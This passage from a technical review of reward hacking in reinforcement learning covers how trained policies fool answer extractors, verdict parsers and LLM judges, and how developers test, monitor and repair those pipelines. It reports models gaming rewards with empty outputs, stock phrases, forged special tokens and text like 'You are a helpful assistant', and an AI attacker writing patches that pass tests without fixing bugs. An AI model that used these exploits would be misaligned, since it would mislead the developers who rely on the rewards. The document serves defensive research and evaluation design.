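- Surround the response with a random marker that changes with every request, so that the policy can't learn to reproduce it.

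None of these gives the guarantee that escaping gives in ordinary software. A JSON parser can't mistake an escaped quotation mark for the end of a string, but a language model can still follow an instruction inside a quoted passage. Rejecting the response is safest where legitimate answers never need such a heading.

The code that fills the template can also have a bug. Suppose it first replaces the placeholder `{response}` with the policy's text and then replaces `{reference}` with the reference answer. If the policy's text is `{reference}`, the second replacement puts the right answer where the response should be. The judge then compares the reference with itself and correctly reports a match. Filling both placeholders in a single pass prevents this. A policy is unlikely to produce the exact placeholder by chance, but the fix is easy.

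### Tokens that change between the policy and the judge

The policy produces tokens, the pipeline decodes them into text, and the judge's tokenizer encodes that text into tokens. The second sequence of tokens can differ from the first even if both models use the same tokenizer. Suppose its vocabulary contains "ticket", "tick" and "et". The policy may sample "tick" and then "et", but the tokenizer would normally encode the word as the single token "ticket".

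Decoding a response to text and re-encoding it can produce different tokens. This rarely affects a judge that scores the whole response, because the text is the same. But if the pipeline assigns rewards to individual tokens, and the scorer counts positions in the re-encoded text while the trainer counts them in the original, every reward after the first difference can go to the wrong token. A trainer that updates the policy on the re-encoded tokens also changes the probability of a different token sequence from the one the policy generated. The trainer should therefore keep the original tokens and use character positions to link them to the scorer's text.

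If the decoder drops special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of a conversation turn, the text on either side may join up. A policy that wrote "1", a special token and "2" could then appear to have answered 12. Rejecting responses with a special token in the middle avoids this.

A judge model may treat special tokens in the response it is grading as part of the prompt's formatting. Each special token has a spelling in ordinary characters, and many tokenizers convert that spelling into the real token wherever it occurs. A response containing the right spelling could end the user's turn and begin the judge's reply with a favourable verdict. To prevent this, the pipeline can encode the response separately, with special-token recognition turned off, and then insert the resulting tokens into the rest of the encoded prompt.

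This would help some judges much more than others. Li and colleagues dropped strings from their test set if they contained a special token, a role name such as "assistant", or a word such as "answer" or "yes". The false positive rate of Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama 3, fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it. The response "Okay," fooled it on between 50% and 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. Removing special tokens from the responses didn't help Qwen3-30B at all.

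### Look-alike letters and inserted symbols

A tokenizer distinguishes characters that look the same to a person. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" have different codes, so swapping one for the other can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Inserting a symbol into a word has a similar effect. Al Masoud and colleagues call it token segmentation bias when a judge's verdict changes because words are split differently. In one study they cite, inserting emojis into harmful text lowered safety judges' detection rate by an average of 12%.

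That result is about hiding harmful content. To earn a reward for a wrong answer, a policy has to make the answer look right, and breaking up its words doesn't obviously do that. Huang and colleagues tested strings in full-width letters, mathematical bold and small capitals, which fooled their fine-tuned judge 24.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 0.2%. These strings worked less often than claims of a positive verdict in ordinary letters on nine of the 16 judges, and more often on four. The strings differed in more than their lettering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, but it gives little reason to think that look-alike letters are especially dangerous for answer grading.

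NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion, turns full-width and bold letters into ordinary ones but doesn't change small capitals or Cyrillic letters. It can also change the value of a mathematical expression. For example, it converts `10²`, which equals 100, to `102`. Mathematical notation therefore needs its own parser, which has to run before the conversion.

In these training runs, policies learned to exploit the reward with empty outputs, stock phrases, single symbols, random characters and headings. None of these exploits clearly depends on how a tokenizer splits words. The nearest case comes from Li and colleagues' runs against the unprotected judge, where the policy repeated the word "Assistant" in 33 MATH outputs and wrote variations on "You are a helpful assistant" in more than 200 GSM8K outputs. The judge rewarded this text, which resembles the role labels and instructions around a chat.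 But the policy wrote it in ordinary words, so it doesn't show that the policy had learned to exploit the tokenizer.

### Reading the verdict

The verdict parser can produce the wrong reward even when the judge is right. The verdict forms in the following table come from the judges of Su, Huang and colleagues, general-verifier, and Li and colleagues, in that order. The careless parsers are hypothetical.

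| Verdict form | Careless parser | What it misreads |
|---|---|---|
| CORRECT or INCORRECT | Searches for "CORRECT" | "INCORRECT", which contains the word |
| 1 or 0 in a box | Reads the first box | Reasoning that quotes a boxed 1 from the response before giving a boxed 0 |
| "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No" | Searches the whole reply for the first phrase | "The student wrote 'Final Decision: Yes' without an answer. Final Decision: No" |
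| "Yes" or "No" as the next token | Picks whichever is more probable | A reply that would have begun with some other word |

In the second and third rows, the policy can influence the parser by writing text the judge is likely to quote. The parser should read only the last line of the judge's reply and require it to match one of the allowed verdicts exactly. If the reply reached its length limit before the verdict, the parser should report no verdict, even if an earlier line contains a matching word.

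The last row avoids text parsing by comparing the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". This was reasonable in Li and colleagues' tests, because the decision came first in all 2,200 replies they checked. But the comparison always picks one of the two words, even when both are unlikely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "No" has 0.001, the parser returns "Yes" although the judge would write something else 99.7% of the time. Requiring the two probabilities to add up to at least, say, 0.9 would catch this.

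Another option is constrained decoding, in which the sampling program restricts the judge's output to the permitted verdicts. This guarantees a readable reply but doesn't make the judge more accurate, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it affects the false positive rate. If a judge starts writing long explanations or answering the question itself, the parser would normally report a growing number of unreadable replies, but constrained decoding hides this warning by forcing a verdict each time. To detect the problem anyway, designers can log the probability that the judge gave to the permitted words before the restriction.

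### What to do with an unreadable verdict

If the parser can't read the judge's reply, the pipeline should record the verdict as missing, because an unreadable reply doesn't show whether the response was right. The pipeline can then query the same judge again or try a second one. If that also fails, it needs a rule for what the trainer receives, and both of the obvious options have problems.

When the judge gives no usable verdict, a reward of 0 penalises a response that may be right. Excluding the response from the update opens the same loophole as with parser crashes, because training then doesn't discourage wrong answers that confuse the judge.

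Leaving out the whole group is safer, because none of its responses then gains an advantage over the others and the policy has no incentive to confuse the judge. This discards eight responses for each missing verdict, which is acceptable if failures are rare. If the judge repeatedly gives unreadable replies for one response but not for others to the same question, that response is probably the cause. It should then get a reward of 0, and someone should read it.

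## Testing and hardening the pipeline before training

Developers can find many of these defects before training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry that builds reinforcement learning environments, report that robustness to reward hacking consistently came up as the most important sign of quality. One founder told them that checking for it takes "many many iterations". They also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so a test that runs on an ordinary computer is cheap by comparison. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, such as checking whether the pipeline rewards an empty string, and to fix any failures before a pilot run.

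### Submissions that should earn nothing

The simplest test sends the pipeline responses that contain no solution.

| Submission | Defect it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing, a space, or a zero-width space | Two failed extractions that match each other, or a judge that answers the question itself |
| One symbol, such as `{` or `:` | A judge that fills in the missing answer |
| The prompt, repeated | A format checker that accepts the example tags in the prompt |
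| Every plausible answer at once | A search for the reference anywhere in the text |
| The same answer to every question | Questions that a policy can get right by guessing |
| The right tags around "I don't know" | A format bonus for a response without an answer |

Several published benchmarks for AI agents would have failed this test. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

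*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that migrates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the behaviour of the old and new code and gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0. The original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 test units, so an empty migration did very well, outscoring the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

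A pipeline can detect an empty submission and still reward it. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring code ignored that result and gave the submission a perfect score.

*Beyond Leaderboards* turns the test into a condition that a metric must meet before anyone optimises against it:

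score of the empty agent + ε ≤ score of a reference agent, with ε > 0

This condition compares averages, so a metric can meet it and still reward empty responses on some tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter checklist that flags every task on which an empty response scores above zero. This rule is better for training, because a low average across other tasks doesn't stop the policy from being rewarded for an empty response on a particular question. If the right action is to do nothing, the designer can require the policy to say so explicitly.

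### Wrong answers with known labels

The next method is metamorphic testing, described earlier, used here mainly to turn correct answers into ones that are certainly wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 40 scientific tasks whose answers are data, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program scaled the reference outputs, added noise, shuffled rows or replaced values with NaN ("not a number"), then ran the 780 damaged versions through the real graders.

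Thirty-five graders accepted no clearly wrong values, apart from errors within their stated precision. Four accepted values that were scaled or corrupted by more than their stated precision. The last one checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum were all NaN.

An AI agent had up to an hour per task to attack the graders, but it failed on all four defective graders that it finished. Damaged answers and deliberate attacks therefore find different defects. An attacker looks for a shortcut, while a damaged answer can show that a tolerance is too wide or that the grader never reads a field.

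For short mathematical answers, useful changes include altering one digit, reversing the sign, changing the unit, dropping one of two solutions, and giving the right value in the reasoning but a wrong final answer. Every part of the answer needs at least one such change. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing the normaliser with pairs that must not match. A pair such as `1,3` and `13` would have exposed the comma rule in NVIDIA's verifier.

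### Comparing a lenient and a strict version

Differential testing lets developers check a verifier on real, unlabeled responses. They run two versions of the verifier on the same responses and read the cases where the verdicts differ. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray tested the method by planting common bugs in three small verifiers and writing a strict counterpart for each.

| Task | Planted bug | Strict version |
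|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accepts the first number anywhere | Reads the marked final answer |
| Mathematics | Accepts an unmarked answer | Requires "Final answer:" or a box |
| Mathematics | Ignores contradictory final answers | Rejects them |
| Mathematics | Accepts a nearby wrong value | Uses a tight tolerance |
| Tool calls | Checks only that the required keys exist | Checks the tool's name and the values |
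| Tool calls | Ignores unexpected fields | Rejects them |
| Tool calls | Keeps one value of a repeated key | Detects the repetition |
| Tool calls | Finds an object inside prose | Requires the response to be exactly one object |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests | Also runs hidden tests |
| Code | Accepts printed text as a result | Requires the exact return value |
| Code | Has no time limit | Stops the program after a set time |

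Each verifier then received constructed responses in ten runs with different random samples. The table gives the number of responses per run and the average share of wrong responses that the buggy version accepted. The strict versions accepted no wrong responses.

| Task | Wrong cases | Right cases | Wrong cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 80 | 83.2% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% |
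| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% |

Ray wrote both the bugs and the cases meant to trigger them, so the high rates are unsurprising and don't indicate how often real verifiers fail. The tool-call and code sets also contained no right answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would have looked perfect on both. A separate test with 20 short programs included four right ones. The buggy verifier accepted all 20, and the strict one accepted only those four.

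The list of disagreements is more useful than the rates. If the lenient version accepts a response and the strict one rejects it, one of them is wrong, and someone has to read the response to find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct, because two versions written by the same programmer may share a mistake.

### Which repairs removed the most errors

Ray also added the strict checks one at a time and counted the wrong cases that still passed.

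| Task | Check added | Wrong cases still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None (first number counts) | 100 of 120 |
| | Answer marker | 28 |
| | No contradictory answers | 28 |
| | Tight number parsing | 0 |
| Tool calls | None (required keys only) | 437 of 500 |
| | Tool name | 374 |
| | Argument values | 187 |
| | No extra fields | 124 |
| | No repeated keys | 62 |
| | Exactly one object | 0 |
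| Code | None (printed text counts) | 55 of 100 |
| | Return value | 26 |
| | Hidden tests | 0 |
| | Function name, then time limit | 0 |

The checks on the answer marker, the argument values and the return value removed the most errors in their respective tasks. But the tool-call numbers mostly reflect how Ray built the test set. Its 500 cases covered eight kinds of mistake, an average of 62.5 cases per kind. Four of the five checks removed 62 or 63 cases each, or about one kind of mistake, while the check on argument values removed 187, or about three kinds. These counts don't measure how often a policy would make those three kinds of mistake, which could be constantly or never.

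The order also affects the counts. The contradiction check removed nothing once the marker was in place, and the last two code checks had nothing left to remove. Such checks may still be necessary. Without a time limit, for instance, one endless program can stall a training run. Developers should therefore rank their own repairs by how often their starting policy triggers each defect, as with exposure.

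### Searching with only the reward

Hand-written test cases cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. A search can find others by trying variations of a response and keeping those the pipeline rewards, as training also does.

Ray ran two simple searches over a pool of response templates. One kept the templates with the highest reward and mutated them. The other, a miniature version of reinforcement learning, stored one number per template and raised it whenever the template earned reward. Ray used the strict verifier only to measure how many of the chosen responses were right, and neither search used its results.

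| Search and task | Reward from the buggy verifier | Share that the strict verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Template search, mathematics | 0.967 | 0.154 |
| Template search, tool calls | 1.000 | 0.150 |
| Miniature reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Miniature reinforcement learning, tool calls | 1.000 | 0.178 |

When the strict verifier gave the reward instead, 76% to 92% of the final responses passed it.

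The search found its first exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. These results reflect the share of exploits in the pool more than the search method. If 86.9% of the tool-call templates were exploits, as in the earlier test set, two random draws would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.131² ≈ 98%.

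Ray then took the exploits, the cases on which the two verifiers disagreed, and mutated them again. After one round, every new case in all three tasks was an exploit, compared with between 51% and 89% before. Blocking the exact string that a search returns is therefore a poor repair, because small changes in wording get around it.

These were toy tasks with planted bugs and no language model, and the searches chose from prewritten templates, so they can't show whether a real policy would write such responses. A developer can make the search more like training by starting from responses the policy has produced, having a language model vary them, and running a trusted check on every response that earns a high reward.

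### The price of a stricter parser

Ray's evidence on existing software is more limited but more realistic. In the comparison described earlier, Math-Verify accepted all ten responses that gave the right value only in prose. A stricter verifier built on SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, rejected all ten but had lower coverage (76% compared with 90%).

Both parsers accepted all 40 right answers, so the stricter one rejected only wrong responses. But a model might write a correct answer in many ways that these 40 constructed examples don't cover. Before choosing the stricter parser, a developer should run both on a few thousand responses from the starting policy and read the right answers that only the lenient one accepts.

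The right fix for those answers depends on why the strict parser rejected them. If the cause is a full stop or another form that's easy to list, the normaliser needs one more exact rule. If the policy can simply switch to the required notation, stating the format in the prompt is enough. A second, more lenient check, such as TinyV, is worth adding mainly when the wording of correct answers varies too much to list.

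Unlike a looser parser, the second check leaves the main rule intact, so developers can switch the check off if something goes wrong. A looser parser mixes newly accepted answers with those the old parser already accepted.

Suppose the strict parser rejects every wrong answer and also a share m of the right ones. Let p be the share of responses that are right, r the share of wrongly rejected answers that the second check recovers, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

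- right answers recovered = p × m × r
- wrong answers rewarded = (1 − p) × f

With m = 10%, r = 60% and f = 2%, the result depends heavily on how good the policy already is:

| Share of responses that are right | Right answers recovered | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% of responses | 1.6% of responses |
| 80% | 4.8% of responses | 0.4% of responses |

On hard questions, this second check would add more false positives than it removed false negatives. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported, so a designer can't do the calculation for it from published figures. They also describe a way to estimate the false negative rate that takes little compute: send about 10% of the rejected answers to a small verifier model. If the verifier finds few right answers among them, the second check isn't worth adding.

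Whatever the design, the second check should receive only answers that passed the format check. Otherwise it becomes another fallback for responses with no answer.

### What a clean test result can prove

Ray's strict mathematics verifier made no false positives in 120 wrong cases. Suppose its true false positive rate is q and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on q with 95% confidence:

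q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Wrong cases tested, with no error | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The same formula applies to false negatives. No rejections among 40 right answers still allows a false negative rate of 7.2%.

These bounds assume that the cases are a random sample, and constructed cases aren't. Suppose the 120 cases were 20 variants each of six mistakes, and the verifier treated all the variants of a mistake alike. The test would then provide only six independent observations, and the bound would be 39%.

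A larger problem is that the 2.5% bound applies to responses like those tested, but training moves the policy towards whichever responses earn reward. A test of 1,000 responses would probably miss a trigger that appears in one response in 10,000, and a developer would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As calculated earlier, a run as long as R1-Zero's would contain about 500 such responses.

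A random sample of the policy's own responses is still useful because it puts an upper bound on how often ordinary mistakes earn reward when training starts. It can't replace a search for unusual mistakes. If that search finds nothing, it gives no similar bound and shows only that one method failed to find any within its budget.

### A short pilot run

A pilot run uses the real policy, prompts and reward pipeline for a limited number of steps, with a trusted check on a sample of the responses. If the pipeline's reward rises and the oracle reward doesn't, the pipeline has a defect that the earlier tests missed. The training runs already described, and two that Gupta and Joshi summarise, give some idea of how long a pilot should be.

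| Exploit | When it appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planning steps instead of a solution | About step 25 | *Stop Summation* |
| A solved problem appended to the answer | Steps 50 to 100 | *ScalePRM* |
| A replaced test function | Steps 80 to 100 | *Steering RL Training* |
| Empty outputs to a judge | Within about 170 steps | Gupta and Joshi |
| Lists of labels instead of a rule | About step 250 | Helff and colleagues |
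| Headings and invented context | About step 400 | Su |
| Single symbols and random characters | About step 450 | Huang and colleagues |
| Biases planted in a judge | Steps 68 to 478, or never for two of eight | Gupta and Joshi |

A pilot of 100 steps would have missed about half of these. The number of responses is a better guide to how much the policy has explored than the number of steps, since R1-Zero produced 512 responses per step and the runs that collapsed onto empty outputs produced only 16. The pilot should also include many hard questions, because an exploit gains the most advantage where right answers are rare.

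If a pilot run uses a different model from the one to be trained, finding no reward hacking is only weak evidence that the pipeline is safe. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get models to learn to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect this was because they used Qwen 3 models, which seem less likely than OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. Piloting with a smaller or weaker model than the one to be trained could similarly make an exploitable pipeline look safe.

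Developers can make the pilot more demanding by first fine-tuning a copy of the policy on a few of the exploits that earlier tests found. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained hacking. Two of the six models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to hack, but their true reward only levelled off. If the copy's exploits become more common during the pilot, the pipeline is rewarding them and needs repair, while a pilot in which they don't is mildly reassuring. Developers shouldn't use the copy for the real run.

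### Repairs that only appeared to work

The best evidence on automatic repair comes from programming tasks, where the defect is usually in the tests rather than a parser. Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a model's code change (a patch) has to pass the project's tests. An AI attacker wrote patches meant to pass without fixing the bug. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches that behaved differently from the official fix passed the tests in 11 tasks (22.4%). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened in an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. Finding no exploits with one attacker therefore doesn't show that another attacker would find none.

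The attacker's successes needed checking too. When Sonnet 5.5 was told to write a wrong patch and didn't see part of the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix. An audit that counts every passing attack as an exploit would exaggerate the problem, and a developer who then changed the tests to block those patches would make them reject correct work.

Rajan's repair loop had a language model write new tests to block the exploits. The loop discarded any test that failed on the official fix, and a judge model decided whether the remaining tests would stop the exploit. The whole loop cost $3.60. The first version of the paper reported that the loop had repaired nine of 11 tasks, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. Rajan has since run the new tests on the actual exploits and corrected the result. Three of the 11 tasks were never hackable, and the loop fixed only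 two of the other eight.

The tests themselves were part of the problem. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the official fix, which shows how easily an automatic repair can create false negatives. The judge was also unreliable. Across four versions of the loop, it said that a test blocked an exploit in 61 cases that could be settled by running the test, and it was right in only 31 of them.

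Rajan's own code also had a bug. The loop looked up each exploit by its position in a results file, but a later run had overwritten that file. As a result, 19 of the 20 exploits that the loop tried to block weren't the confirmed ones, and the code raised no error.

The method worked much better when Rajan checked repairs by running the tests instead of relying on the judge's opinion. A repair counted only if the new test passed on the correct patch and failed on the wrong one. On SWE-smith, a public training set, this produced working tests for 290 of 324 patches that had earned reward despite being wrong. Models rather than people had judged those patches wrong, so the total is uncertain, but the repairs are easy to confirm.

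The same standard suits parsers. Each repair needs at least two stored responses. One is the exploit, which the old parser accepts and the new one must reject. The other is a similar correct answer, which both parsers must accept.

### A leak that did little harm

Repairing tests is worthwhile only if their defects affect training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured that effect in the experiment with weak Python tests mentioned earlier, with the main comparisons fixed in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps per run. Five runs used the original tests, which averaged about three per task, and five used stricter tests, which averaged about 105. Everything else was the same.

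The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks they scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The false rewards also did not spread when Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter new tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, so overly strict tests can't account for all of the failures. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter ones, so the training update could only favour doubtful code.

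A likely reason this didn't spread is that each leak was specific to one task. A program that gets past the weak tests for one problem doesn't help with the next, so the policy had no general trick to learn. In the task with the most persistent leak, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the tests rewarded existing errors rather than leading to new ones.

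Defects in auxiliary components usually lack this protection. An extractor processes every response, so one trigger can work on every question, as "python" did in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Zhang's result therefore makes scattered errors in individual tests less worrying, but not bugs in shared code. It also covers only small models and short tasks.

Zhang's method for finding leaky tasks takes little enough compute for others to copy. Before training, the model writes 16 programs per task, and a task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the stricter ones. The ranking of tasks by leakiness agreed closely with where false rewards later occurred (a rank correlation of 0.80). Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all false rewards.

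The audit was less reliable on hard tasks, where few programs passed. Three tasks across the three models had a measured leakiness of zero, yet more than half of their rewards during training were false. Each zero was based on at most four passing programs, and Zhang calculates that finding no errors in four is consistent with a true error rate as high as 60%. Responses from the training runs exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean, so it would be sensible to repeat the audit on responses from the pilot.

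### Rules for the finished pipeline

The simplest way to enforce the single-parser rule from the threat model is to keep later stages from accessing the raw response. Tests have to cover the complete pipeline as well as its parts, because components that pass their own tests can still handle the same response differently.

The policy also needs an explicit channel for its answer, such as a separate field or a tool call that submits it, and text anywhere else never counts as an answer. The grader can then distinguish an empty channel, which means the policy gave no answer, from the word "none", which can be a correct answer to a question with no solutions. The same distinction would have separated refusals from silence in τ-bench. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend giving judges specific claims or actions instead of the full record of what an agent did.

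The pipeline should log errors as errors and count its own failures separately from unreadable answers and timeouts. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, drawing on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, warns against code that silently returns a default value after a timeout. Auriel W advises stopping at once when something breaks and keeping the broken episodes out of training. If more than 5% of episodes fail, the advice is to repair the environment before blaming the model.

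Excluding failures is safe only if the policy can't cause them. As with unreadable verdicts, the pipeline can score the response again, but on a fresh machine, and give it 0 if scoring fails again. Wang and colleagues add that evaluators shouldn't silently leave crashed tasks out of the total, since this raises the reported score.

Finally, developers should fix the version of every component, including libraries, settings, prompt templates, judge models and the test data. Rajan's overwritten results file shows that data needs this as much as code does. Each stored reward should carry an identifier for the exact versions that produced it. After any change, even a routine library update, developers should rerun the whole set of tests, including every exploit found so far.

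## Watching the training run and repairing it

A reward pipeline that passed every test can still fail partway through training, because the policy starts writing kinds of responses that the tests didn't cover. The most direct way to notice this is to score a sample of current responses with a more trusted check and log that score, called the oracle reward, beside the training reward.

The monitoring schedule in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is a reasonable one to copy. The paper trains a policy on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. Every 20 steps, the policy answers a separate set of questions, and both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade each response. The log records the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

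Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that reacts sooner. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three of a group of frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

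The same measure works for an answer extractor. Suppose the policy earns reward on 600 of 1,000 test questions at one checkpoint, and 30 of those rewards are false. At the next checkpoint it earns reward on 640 questions, and 60 of the rewards are false. The overall false share has risen only from 5% to 9%, but if 50 of the questions are newly rewarded and 30 of those rewards are false, the false share among new rewards is 60%.

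Most of the sample should come from rewarded responses, since only those can be false positives, with a smaller sample of rejected ones to find false negatives. As in testing before training, a random sample of about 300 rewarded responses has a 95% chance of including at least one with an error that affects 1% of them.

### Cheaper signals

Simple counts can cover every response between oracle checks. Each one exposes some of the exploits described so far and misses others.

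| Signal | Exploits it can show | Exploits it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward beside oracle reward | Anything common enough to appear in the sample | Rare exploits, and those that also fool the oracle |
| Parse failures, by component and cause | Answers that crash one parser and reach a weaker fallback | Wrong answers that parse cleanly, such as `1, 2` for 12 |
| Response length | Empty outputs, stock phrases, padding | One trigger word in an ordinary response |
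| Number of steps | Splitting and merging | Planning steps with no solution |
| Number of boxes and answer tags | Appended problems, several marked answers | Several answers inside one box |
| Most frequent openings | "Thought Process:", "Certainly" | Random characters, and triggers that come later in the response |
| Share of groups with equal rewards | A plateau where nearly everything passes | Exploits that still compete with right answers |

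Averages can hide an exploit in its early stages. If 3% of responses become empty, the average length falls by only about 3%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation, but the share of responses under ten tokens jumps from almost nothing to 3%. A list of frequent openings is hard to interpret without the same list from the first steps of the run. Comparing short phrases from anywhere in rewarded responses also helps, because a trigger like "python" may not come first.

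These counts don't show whether a pattern is an exploit or a harmless habit. A rise in the number of boxed answers may only mean that the policy has learned the required notation, so someone still has to read the responses behind an unusual change.

### What the training record cannot reveal

The training record consists of the prompts, the responses, their rewards and anything computed from them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that even a complete record cannot in general reveal false positives.

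Their model has a fixed verifier that accepts every right response and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that it accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is p, while the probability of a right response is

correctness = p × (1 − q)

The reward therefore depends only on how many responses pass, not on how many of those are right. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward gains 20 points but correctness falls from 0.54 to 0.48. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

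p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the loss from accepted responses turning into wrong ones, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted. The proof covers idealised training with exact, infinitely small updates, in which p never falls. In that setting, some later policy has a higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one exactly when the inequality holds at some point in the run.

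Moya, Thornley and Lin also work out when q grows. For each group of responses, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the group's log probability fastest. The wrong share q grows exactly when

(s_wrong − s_right) · (s_right − s_rejected) + q × ‖s_wrong − s_right‖² > 0

Here "wrong" means wrong but accepted. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so false positives can lead to more false positives. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour right responses over rejected ones also favour wrong responses over right ones. For example, if right responses tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and exploits are shorter still, then a model that learns to be brief moves past right answers towards exploits.

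In a small simulation, the change in correctness depended on the starting value of q. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The training record alone can't show whether the verifier accepts wrong responses. Suppose two designers use the same verifier, but one considers every accepted response right and the other considers some of them wrong. Their training runs would produce the same records with the same probabilities, because training doesn't depend on the designer's opinion. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise an alarm equally often for both. For the same reason, no rule for adjusting the updates can guarantee fewer false positives without sometimes sacrificing right answers.

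The proof's only assumption about correctness is that rejected responses are wrong. In practice, people know more. Anyone who reads a response to "What is 2+2?" that lists every number from 0 to 100 can see that it isn't an answer. Reading the logs is therefore still useful despite the theorem, because readers bring knowledge that the record doesn't contain.

### An agent that reads the logs

A language model can supply some of the same knowledge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an auditing agent and tested it on runs where they knew when the hacking began. In these runs, they added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular layout. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

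To date the start of hacking, they measured the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. They set the start at the earliest step where each measurement had passed its threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

The agent saw the steps, prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut occurred, and narrowed down the step at which it began. The table compares the best version of the agent with a simpler monitor that judged each response separately.

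| Feature and dataset | Hacking began | Agent's estimate | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Certain words, instruction following | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Layout, instruction following | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Blessings, health | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The agent flagged all six runs and, in five of them, estimated when the hacking began to within 16 steps. Comparing responses over time seems to matter most, since a single response that ends with a blessing doesn't look like cheating. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also flagged every run but dated some of them badly. For example, one version placed the layout exploit at step 121.

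Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't measure false alarms. The planted features were also visible to any careful reader. An agent that can't run the parser might do worse on a parser bug, where the exploit could be one misplaced comma.

The same experiment shows why the oracle needs to be chosen carefully. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored lower than the one trained on the clean score on a strict test of instruction following (23.7 versus 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges (10.5 versus 8.5). Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case in which a policy's outputs fooled both the training judge and the stronger judge meant to check that judge. For short answers, a separately written parser, with a person reading the disagreements, is a safer oracle than another judge.

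### How audits restore control

An audit establishes whether one accepted response is really right. Moya, Thornley and Lin use such audits to correct the training update itself:

update direction = g − λ × P∇h

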